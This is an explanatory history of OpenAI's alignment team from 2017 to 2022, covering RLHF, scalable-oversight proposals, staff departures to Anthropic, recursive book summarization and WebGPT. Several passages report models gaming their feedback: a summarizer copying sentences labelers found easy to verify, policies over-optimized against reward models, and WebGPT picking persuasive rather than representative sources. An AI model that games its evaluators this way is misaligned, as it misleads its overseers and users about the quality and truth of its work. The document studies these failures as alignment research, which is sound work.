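# OpenAI's alignment team, 2021 to 2022

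## Alignment research at OpenAI before 2021

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. Part of its research is on alignment, which means making an AI system do what the people it serves intend, including what they leave unsaid, such as that they want true answers. In 2021 and 2022, a small alignment team led by Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe built InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 language model that follows instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team also trained models to help people check the work of other models, and in August 2022 it published a plan for having AI systems do alignment research themselves. Most of this work built on earlier research. The training method dates from 2017, the ideas about checking date from 2018, and much of the practical know-how came from a group that Paul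 Christiano led in 2020.

### Predicting text and following instructions

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a pretrained model. It was trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet. At each step, the model assigned a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and was then adjusted to give the actual next token a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

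Training a model to predict internet text does not directly teach it to carry out requests. Suppose a user types "Write a short letter declining a wedding invitation." On the internet, that line might appear above such a letter, but it could just as easily appear in a workbook's list of exercises, where the most likely continuation is another exercise. A model that writes the next exercise has predicted well but has not helped the user. Users could work around this by typing the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted. To get a summary, for example, they could type several articles, each followed by a good summary, and then the article they wanted summarized.

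Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on good answers written by people, helps, but it still trains the model to reproduce text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with this. The training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating the poor examples in the data along with the good ones. Finally, when the model writes on its own, it can drift into text unlike anything in its training, and the quality of its writing then drops.

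In the autumn of 2020, Christiano posted a hiring notice, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies' programs call the model, and he thought the product would be much better if it were "trying to help the user" instead of predicting internet text. One reader replied that they would happily pay for the best possible text predictor, but not for one compromised by somebody else's idea of helpfulness. Christiano agreed that "helpful" is hard to define, but he still preferred a model that imitates a person trying to be helpful to one that imitates a person writing an article. He added that few API customers want to predict what people write on the internet.

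### Learning from comparisons

OpenAI came to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this. People compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any output a score that predicts how much people would like it. The first model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that score highly. TIME describes Christiano, who joined OpenAI in 2017, as one of the method's principal architects.

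Its first large success did not involve language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically. (Leike was then at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.) Nobody knows, for example, how to compute from a robot's sensor readings whether it has scrambled an egg properly. Demonstrating the task may be no easier if the robot's body is nothing like a human one, but people can often recognize the right behavior when they see it. Contractors therefore watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The reward model learned from these choices while the agent (the program in training) practised against the reward model's latest predictions, and clips of the agent's newest behavior went back to the contractors.

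On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human choices did nearly as well as one trained on the true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each. The agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because contractors gave it credit for any progress toward passing other cars, but it never learned to clear the first level of Qbert, where short clips are confusing to watch. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, with 900 choices in under an hour. The curves for real human feedback each come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. The low cost of the feedback was the more important result. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke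 to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. In these experiments, 5,000 judgments took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

In one experiment, the researchers collected choices only at the start of training, and the agent learned to satisfy a reward model that had captured only part of the goal. At Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

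Christiano had wanted to move to language models immediately, but a prototype in mid-2017 looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team to work on language models in 2018. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) presented the team's first results, using GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Paid contractors called labelers read a passage from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most cheerful one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. Tuning on about 5,000 of these choices was enough for labelers to prefer the tuned model's text to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description.

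Summarization went less well. After 60,000 judgments, the model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". On news articles, 98 percent of the sentences in its summaries were copied from the source. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for posts from the forum site Reddit. They liked summaries from a trivial program that copied the first three sentences even better. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are quick to verify. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, and the model had learned what the labelers judged.

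Another accident in the same project came from a programming error that reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, which normally keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of the original model. With both signs reversed, the text stayed fluent, but training favored whatever labelers rated lowest. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

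Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization in 2020, with the task of summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, a sentence or two. They spent much of their effort on the labelers. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of a live stream, answered questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking the labelers' judgments against their own. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). The team gathered 64,832 comparisons and trained two GPT-3-style models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

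The researchers compared the models' summaries with those written by each post's author. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summary to the author's 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43 percent. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but labelers still preferred its summaries about 65 percent of the time after a correction for length. Both this model and the smaller one also summarized news articles well without any training on news.

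This was a strong result for RLHF, but it left open how much of the gain came from the method and how much from better human data. The comparisons had taken thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the team could not afford to have people write an equally expensive set of excellent summaries for the supervised model to learn from. The team also found that when it trained a model too hard against an earlier reward model, the model produced summaries that the reward model scored highly but labelers disliked. OpenAI researchers studied this problem at length in 2022.

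### When people cannot judge the answer

All of these experiments relied on labelers who could tell good output from bad. A two-sentence summary of a forum post takes a minute to check. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) listed tasks whose results people cannot easily check: machine code, which few people can read; a corporate network, which is too complex to survey; and a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects take time to appear. In such cases, RLHF trains a model to produce what looks right to the labeler. The copied summaries of 2019 had shown that this can be far from what the researchers want, even on an easy task. Scalable oversight is the attempt to give a model reliable feedback on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided.

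A labeler with one afternoon could struggle to decide whether a model's 400-page report on the safety of a dam is correct. By 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had proposed three ways to help people evaluate model outputs that are hard to check.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem from solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version. A person answers a question with a model's help, the model is trained to imitate their joint answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The labeler with the dam report would ask the model small questions, such as whether the flood figures in chapter 3 agree with the appendix, and combine the replies into a verdict. The model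 would then learn to give such verdicts directly, and in the next round the labeler could use it on questions that span ten reports. The method assumes that a hard question can be split into smaller ones whose answers a person can combine. Christiano and colleagues tested the training on algorithmic problems, which does not show whether the assumption holds for a task like judging a dam report.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue in front of a human judge. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model might defend the dam report while the other objects that a table on page 212 assumes a lower water level than the rest of the report. The judge then needs to read only page 212 of the 400-page report. Irving and colleagues hope that a lie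 is easier to refute than the truth, so that a skilled debater has no reason to lie. They support this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time and no help can settle problems in the class NP, roughly those where a proposed solution is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger and that includes working out who wins many two-player games.

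The evidence on debate is mixed. In a first test by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It got 59.4 percent right, and 88.9 percent when two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano held debates between people, mainly on counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that they ran into "obfuscated arguments", in which the debater on the wrong side could build a chain of reasoning so long and tangled that the honest debater had no short, simple rebuttal. In later tests on questions about short stories, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help the judges. Longer debates did help, with judges who could question the debaters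 but could not read the story.

Recursive reward modeling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, is the proposal closest to RLHF. People first train helper models on narrow tasks that they can judge directly. For the dam report, one helper might summarize chapters, another check the arithmetic and a third look up the cited measurements. The labeler then uses the helpers to grade whole reports, and those grades train the model that writes reports. That model can in turn help people evaluate something harder. Leike and colleagues regarded this as a form of iterated amplification in which the model learns from a reward model instead of by imitation. The method assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, just as it is easier to check that a round trip visits every town on a map once than to find such a trip. They acknowledged that this fails for yes-or-no answers, which are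 as hard to judge as to produce unless the model must also explain them. If the labeler forgets to check some aspect of the report, the new model may do anything with that aspect. They also did not know whether a helper's small mistakes would grow from one round to the next or die out, which determines whether the scheme can go beyond a few rounds. They warned readers that the plan was not certain to work.

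### The Reflection team

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over his team, called Reflection. The team carried out the 2020 summary study. By that autumn it had seven members, and about 70 people outside the team supplied human judgments and other input for its experiments.

In his hiring notice, Christiano divided the team's effort into three parts. About a fifth went into applying existing methods to the GPT-3 that customers were using, work that Ryan Lowe came to lead. Sixty percent went into tasks too hard for people to evaluate, specifically summarizing texts longer than a labeler had time to read. The plan was for weaker models that handled short passages to help people oversee stronger models that handled long ones, which applied the ideas of 2018 to real language for the first time at OpenAI. The remaining fifth covered debates between people and conceptual work on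 problems that nobody yet knew how to oversee. Christiano thought the biggest of these was whether a human overseer could use knowledge that a model had gained in training but the overseer lacked. He expected successful ideas to move up through the three parts, from concept to prototype to product.

Christiano also thought that the work could directly reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, and wrote that it was not "a warm-up problem". The notice quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about alignment, who had called the summary study "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". Christiano wrote in the comments that this was not an endorsement, and that Yudkowsky still thought the team "pretty doomed" because, in Yudkowsky's view, it was only moving the hardest difficulties into the part of the plan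 that was still vague. Christiano was more hopeful, and planned to hire one or two more people over the following months.

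## The departures of 2020 and 2021 and the rebuilt team

Many people left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, including Christiano, who left a few months after he posted the hiring notice. On 29 December 2020, the company announced in *Organizational update from OpenAI* that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the research direction with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. The project became Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

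OpenAI did not name the colleagues. Readers of a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* (2020), worked out much of the list from Twitter posts and LinkedIn profiles. Their list included Chris Olah, who led research on interpretability (looking inside a model to find out how it produces its outputs), the policy director Jack Clark, and Amodei's sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy. Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell left around the same time. At least one person on the list left for a project of his own instead of joining Amodei, but a reader who returned to the thread later estimated that 90 percent of the people it discussed were working at Anthropic.

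Christiano left OpenAI separately, at the end of January 2021. He gave no reason for leaving. In April he wrote in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021) that he was working full-time on the center, a new non-profit of which he was the only member. He planned to work on theory, and he thought there was a good chance that it would produce large improvements within a few years and that leading AI laboratories would adopt them. He now worked mainly on conceptual problems, which had been a small part of his team's work at OpenAI.

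Christiano's successor, Jan Leike, came from DeepMind. In the *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* thread, one reader wondered what alignment research OpenAI had left, and another replied that Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team. The reply followed the news of Christiano's exit, which suggests that Leike arrived around the beginning of 2021. He had already helped to invent the methods the team was using, through the 2017 experiments and his work on recursive reward modeling.

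### Reasons for the split

In its first public account, OpenAI supported the move and mentioned only one difference, that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research." At a meeting that month, Amodei had told colleagues that both sides wanted safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

In the same notice, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called safety a key part of her new job. Murati's approach was to put models carefully into products and learn from that how to deploy them safely, while still publishing research that did not depend on immediate product goals. This arrangement brought safety research closer to the commercial side of the company as a group that wanted less product work was leaving.

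Much fuller accounts appeared in 2025 and 2026, and they describe a conflict that had lasted for years. Keach Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders for *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article. She reports that in 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested raising money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

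Brockman says he was not serious. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that executives had discussed the idea with at least one potential donor (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*, 2026). OpenAI abandoned the idea after several employees talked about quitting.

Farrow and Marantz also describe a dispute over OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles. In the charter, OpenAI promised that if another project with similar values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. When OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with keeping this promise at the top. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was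 just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and had a colleague confirm it. Altman told the magazine that he does not remember this.

Other quarrels were about power and credit. Hagey reports that in 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman accepted, but Amodei then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him if he did the job badly. Amodei later kept Brockman out of the research on language models. He also complained that Altman played down his contributions, and was angry that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman made Amodei vice president of research in 2019, the terms included equal publicity with Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei agreed not to denigrate projects that others wanted to pursue but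 he did not believe in.

The truce lasted a few months. Altman then called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman denied having made the claim. Altman told The New Yorker that he remembered it somewhat differently and had accused them only of "political behavior". In March 2020 he asked the senior staff to review one another in writing. Brockman wrote that Daniela abused her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and she answered him point by point.

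Near the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at the company, he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company tries to improve the world by building and selling products, while a public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the best mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market, and he classed OpenAI as a market company. His memo and OpenAI's notice both point to a disagreement over how much of the work should be about products.

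Sutskever gave his view under oath on 1 October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman and others. A federal jury later sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025) covers a memo Sutskever had written to OpenAI's board on why it should dismiss Altman. In it, he wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he criticized Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He testified that the conditions seemed unfair to him and that Altman should have rejected them outright, but also that he did not know precisely what they were. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

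None of these witnesses is neutral. Farrow and Marantz relied partly on Amodei's notes, in which he wrote that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." They acknowledge that the notes list many alleged deceptions that might each look minor alone, with no single decisive piece of evidence. The quarrels about safety are also hard to separate from those about power. Amodei's demand to report to the board would have raised his position, but also given him a way to enforce safety promises that he believed Altman had broken.

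The leavers' early silence is only weak evidence that they parted on good terms, because OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it. The journalist Kelsey Piper later wrote that the company had released most of them from these agreements, except where the agreements bound both sides. Piper thought these exceptions probably included the agreements with Anthropic's leaders.

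### Did the alignment researchers leave for Anthropic?

The departures gave many outsiders the impression that OpenAI's alignment researchers had moved to Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee, disputed this in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022). He wrote that, apart from interpretability, the main group working on alignment at the end of 2020 was Christiano's Reflection team. Four of the team's seven members at that time still worked at OpenAI in August 2022, and none worked at Anthropic.

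Hilton disclosed at the top of the post that he was writing about his own employer, that Altman and Murati had reviewed his draft, and that Leike, Lowe and others had given him feedback. He added that publishing it was his own choice and the views were his own. Readers can easily check the count against the 2020 summary paper, which names the team's members.

Several commenters accepted the numbers but thought they gave the wrong impression. One argued that many people had joined OpenAI out of concern about safety and then worked in engineering or other roles outside alignment. A substantial number of them left in the same period. Some went to Anthropic, and others joined Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit, or started something of their own. The commenter thought they had become less hopeful about doing safety research at OpenAI without Amodei.

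Another commenter checked public profiles and found that the losses looked heavier after accounting for seniority. The Reflection team had lost its leader. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had overseen the team or helped with its direction, had gone to Anthropic. Dario had led AI safety work at OpenAI before his promotion and was an author of the summary paper, though Hilton did not count him as one of the seven. The commenter warned that LinkedIn profiles are a poor guide to what people contributed, and that the list did not show why anyone had left. A former employee wrote in the same discussion that people concerned about safety had opposed several decisions that sped up AI development. The former employee added that this was "ultimately related to many departures though not directly my own".

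Hilton then added a sentence to his post saying that the count did not give a complete picture of the split. At the end of 2023 he wrote that mentioning Anthropic was his main regret about the post. He had wanted to show that OpenAI still had the capacity to do alignment research, and he could have made that point without it. In March 2026 he warned readers of *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. But he still roughly stood by a May 2024 review in which he had withdrawn two of his opinions about the leadership and kept all of his factual claims, including the count. Since he no longer trusts the company, he has little reason to defend a number that flatters it, so the count is probably sound.

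Most of the team that ran the human-feedback experiments stayed at OpenAI, and those who left did not go to Anthropic, so the popular claim is wrong about them. It is much closer to the truth about the senior people around that team, because OpenAI lost its vice president of research, its policy director and the head of interpretability to Anthropic. The people who remained knew how to collect good comparisons and train models on them, but they had fewer senior allies when the company had to choose between safety and other priorities.

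The split hurt interpretability research most. Hilton listed as accurate the impression that most of this research at OpenAI stopped afterwards. Several of Olah's former colleagues stayed at the company, but most of them moved to other subjects. This affected the kind of alignment research OpenAI could do. Under RLHF, people judge a model by its outputs, so two models that give the same answers for different reasons receive the same score. Interpretability research might in principle tell them apart, but OpenAI was now doing little of it.

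### The team under Leike and Lowe

OpenAI renamed Reflection the Alignment team, which Leike led with Ryan Lowe. By August 2022, Hilton described teams with two purposes. Practical alignment meant making the models OpenAI was selling as aligned as possible. Scalable alignment meant finding methods for models whose work people can no longer supervise unaided, in the hope that the methods would still work for AGI. The teams worked closely together.

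Christiano's hiring notice made a similar division, and Hilton's examples of recent work covered both sides. InstructGPT was a product that customers could use, while projects on summarizing whole books and on models that criticize their own answers were meant to help people judge difficult work. Hilton also listed WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and cites what it finds.

Hilton estimated that about 100 researchers at OpenAI worked on capabilities (making models more able), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Researchers made up around half of the organization, and about a fifth of researchers worked on alignment. At most four of the 30 alignment researchers could have belonged to the original Reflection team, so nearly all had joined OpenAI since or come from other groups. The estimate covers everyone who did alignment research, not just one team, so it is not directly comparable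 with Reflection's seven members.

The number also depends on what counts as alignment. When asked in the comments, Hilton explained that he had counted people on projects like the four he listed. He left out the applied staff, who worked on OpenAI's commercial activities, and people who worked on measures such as adjusting prompts to reduce bias. One commenter put the number at about ten full-time researchers, or slightly fewer, because he thought WebGPT and InstructGPT were mainly capabilities research. Other critics went further and compared Hilton's post to corporate public relations. The disagreement over the number was mostly about InstructGPT and WebGPT, which made the models more useful to customers as well as more likely to do what they wanted.

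Hilton named six other teams where people were doing work that seemed useful for reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster): reinforcement learning, human data, policy research, security, applied safety, and trust and safety. The first two were close to the alignment team's work, because training on human feedback needs both reinforcement learning and a steady supply of human judgments. Within policy research, a governance team advised the company's leaders on how to avoid existential risk.

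Hilton believed OpenAI released models both to earn money for further research and to learn about safety from how people used them. Murati had described much the same plan in December 2020. The plan gave the alignment team real users to learn from, but it also tied part of the team's work to what customers wanted.

Sutskever was the most senior person to move toward alignment. Hilton reported that he had recently begun to spend half of his time on safety. Leaders had also told staff at several company-wide meetings that safety work would have to grow, and had encouraged them to learn about alignment. Hilton offered this as evidence that OpenAI's leaders took existential risk seriously. Half of Sutskever's time was a real commitment, since he was the company's chief scientist and had been responsible for all its research. The meetings are weaker evidence, because encouraging people to learn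 about a subject takes little effort. By May 2024 Hilton was less sure what the leaders had believed or cared about.

He also said that the company's leaders controlled staffing and resources, while the researchers largely chose their own directions because they knew the subject best. So Leike and Lowe could decide what their researchers worked on, but the size of the team depended on Altman and the other executives. Hilton thought they should make it larger because he believed an additional researcher would do considerably more good in alignment than in capabilities, especially in scalable alignment.

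## The experiments of 2021: book summaries, sourced answers and truthfulness

Christiano's plan to have models summarize texts too long for a labeler to read led to a paper in September 2021, eight months after he left. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the alignment team trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. All seven authors worked on the project as members or managers of the team. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang were the main authors, and Christiano and Leike managed the team.

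A labeler took more than 12 hours on average to read one of the books, and another hour to summarize it. In the time that labelers spent on about 100,000 smaller tasks, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books. The team chose fiction because they thought it was the hardest kind of text to summarize. A sentence in a novel usually describes a small event, so a model cannot summarize the book just by copying sentences, as the 2019 news summarizer had done with articles.

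### Cutting a novel into pieces

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, too few for a whole book, and a busy labeler couldn't read a whole book either. OpenAI addressed both problems by splitting the task. For a hypothetical novel of 108,000 words, or roughly 144,000 tokens, a simple program would cut the text into 240 chunks of about 600 tokens, at paragraph breaks where possible. The model would then summarize each chunk in at most 128 tokens.

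The program then joins these summaries in order, twelve at a time, into 20 new texts. The model summarizes each text in at most 192 tokens, so each summary now covers about 5,400 words of the novel. At the third level, the program joins the 20 summaries into three groups of six or seven, and the model summarizes each group in up to 384 tokens. Finally, the model condenses those three summaries into one of at most 384 tokens, or just under 300 words. In total, it writes 264 summaries on four levels. The real books were similar, averaging about 200 chunks and 20 second-level summaries.

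A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, because the reader does not know, for example, who "he" is or why he is hiding. The program therefore also gives the model as many of its earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. Since every task consists of text to summarize and summaries of the story so far, the team could train one model for all levels.

### Judging one summary at a time

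Labelers saw only the text that the model had just summarized and chose the better of two summaries of it. On the bottom level, this text was about 450 words of the novel, which took two and a half minutes to read. Labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage with one another, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. On the second level, they read a dozen short summaries and judged how well the new one condensed them. People who had not read the novel could do this, since they only had to decide whether the summary was an accurate, coherent and complete account of the text in front of them. The team also asked them to judge each summary by how well it used its length, because labelers in 2020 had tended to prefer longer ones.

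Here the model helped people to supervise it, as in recursive reward modeling. Its earlier summaries spared the labeler from reading 5,400 words, but the labeler had to trust them. If the summary of chunk 31 says that the wrong brother died, the labeler cannot notice the mistake at the next level, and may even mark down a summary that names the right brother, because it contradicts the text on the screen.

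Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers go back to the original text and use the lower summaries only as an aid, so that the rating of the final summary measured how well it summarized the book. They settled for a simpler version because their models could read so little text at once, and because the other would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work. As a result, the feedback covered each summarizing step separately but never the process as a whole.

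The team followed the 2020 summary study in training with supervised fine-tuning first and RLHF afterwards. They started with the first dozen chunks of each book, added the one second-level summary above them, and moved on to whole books only when these summaries looked reasonable. Labelers would have wasted their time on the upper levels if the summaries at the bottom were poor.

The project also helped to separate the effect of RLHF from that of better human data, which the 2020 study could not do. This time the same labelers wrote the example summaries and made the comparisons. On passages from the opening chapters, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 examples. With half as much data, the two approaches did about equally well. RLHF therefore accounted for part of the gain, at least once the model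 had learned the basics from examples. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect as examples.

### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020, as listed by the website Goodreads, because they were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. This precaution was necessary because, in a separate test on older books and film scripts, plain GPT-3 answered questions about the stories extremely well without seeing any summary, presumably from memory.

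Two labelers read each of the 40 books and wrote their own summaries. They then rated the model's summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. The best version of the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, earned a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent. Some human summaries received the same scores, but human summaries were much better on average.

Most of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Labelers complained most that the model confused characters and credited them with one another's actions. It often missed the point of the story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The model overemphasized the early chapters and handled flashbacks badly. Its general knowledge sometimes caused errors too. A summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear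 only in the other books.

Some of these failures come from splitting the book into chunks. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the chunk does not. A detective story may depend on a detail that looks trivial in chapter 2, and a marriage may deteriorate through dozens of slights, each too small for a chapter summary. Once the lowest-level summaries omit such details, even a skilled summarizer can't recover them at higher levels. The 2018 proposals were based on the assumption that people can divide a hard task into parts and combine the results, which was only partly true for novels. The assumption may hold better for other texts. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but they included the two with the highest-rated summaries.

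Training on the upper levels also gave disappointing results. A model trained only on the first dozen chunks and the summary above them did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. The last large model the team trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team suspected that mistakes in the lower summaries made the labelers' judgments less reliable at higher levels, but had no good explanation for the decline and could not rule out a bug.

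This weakens the experiment as evidence for scalable oversight. Labelers trained a model to summarize books they had not read, which nobody had done before with a task of this size. But the feedback that relied most on the model's help produced no measurable improvement, and the team still had to pay people to read the books to find out how good the final summaries were.

### Answers with quoted sources

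Checking a model's work can require knowledge as well as time. A labeler can read a paragraph about how vaccines work in a minute without knowing whether it is true. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) presented a model that supports its answers with quotations from web pages, so that labelers could check an answer against its quotations instead of researching the subject themselves.

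The 18 authors all worked at OpenAI, but the paper does not list their teams. Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman led the work. Wu and Ouyang, from the book project, gave advice, and Wu also worked on the code. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both left the company, had also influenced the project. Christiano was one of those who suggested it, and Amodei had suggested working on factual errors in language models.

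GPT-3 could handle only text, so the researchers built a browser without pictures or a mouse. At each step, the model receives a written description of the situation, including the question and the visible part of the current page. It responds with one command, such as one to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or go back. The browser carries out the command and returns a new description, which is the model's only input at the next step.

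If somebody asks why onions make people cry, the model might search Bing for the question, open the second result, jump to the word "enzyme" and use the quote command on two sentences. The browser saves the quotation with the page's title and domain. When the model ends the search, or reaches a limit on steps or on the total length of quotations, it receives the question and its quotations and writes an answer that cites them.

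A pretrained model cannot use these commands without training, so contractors first demonstrated them. They used an easier-to-use version of the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, nearly all from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model learned to imitate their commands and answers through supervised fine-tuning. Contractors also compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times. The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. A one-point difference between two answers' reward scores corresponds to a predicted 73 percent chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

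Nakano and colleagues tried two ways of using this score. The first was reinforcement learning, as in the book project. The second was best-of-n selection, also called rejection sampling, which involves no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the same question n times, with a new search each time, and the user sees only the answer that the reward model scores highest.

With n set to 64, a kind of answer that the model produces once in 64 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once. Selection can make such rare answers common, but only if the fine-tuned model is capable of writing them. It also takes more computing, because the model must search and answer 64 times for each question.

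Best-of-64 selection worked better than reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the model that had only been fine-tuned 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for reinforcement learning, and combining the two methods added little. The researchers suggested several reasons, including that web searches are unpredictable, so it helps to try many and choose in hindsight. They also suggested that because the reward model had learned mostly from answers by fine-tuned models, with or without selection, its scores may have been less reliable for the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produced.

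The best system used the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64 selection. Labelers preferred its answers to those of human contractors using the same browser 56 percent of the time. A perfect imitator would score 50 percent, so this suggests that the system had learned something beyond imitation from the comparisons. In a second test, new labelers preferred its answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. For this test, the researchers removed the citations and gave the labelers only minimal instructions, so that the model's answers would not win simply by looking scholarly.

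Nakano and colleagues trusted the 56 percent from the comparison with the contractors more than the Reddit result. Many questions on the forum attract only a few careless answers, and people go there for simple explanations in somebody's own words, which the model had not learned to write. The labelers in the Reddit test also saw no sources, so they had little chance of catching errors. Even the comparison with the contractors measured which answers labelers preferred, not whether the answers were true. The researchers did not directly test how often the model made things up, because labelers found subtle inventions hard to spot.

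### Sources that merely persuade

Labelers can judge whether a quotation supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true, and they agree about it more often. But the model chooses the quotations, and Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards it for picking sources that labelers will find convincing, even when those sources do not fairly represent the evidence. For example, if someone asks why an herb cures headaches, and only one of ten studies found any effect, an answer that quotes that study accurately will satisfy a labeler who checks only the quotation. A fair answer would have disputed the premise that the herb works.

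The WebGPT researchers saw early signs of the problem, since the model usually accepted a question's assumptions. They expected it to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. They proposed debate as one remedy, in which models also look for evidence against a claim. Citations can also make false answers more dangerous, because users are more likely to rely on answers that look authoritative.

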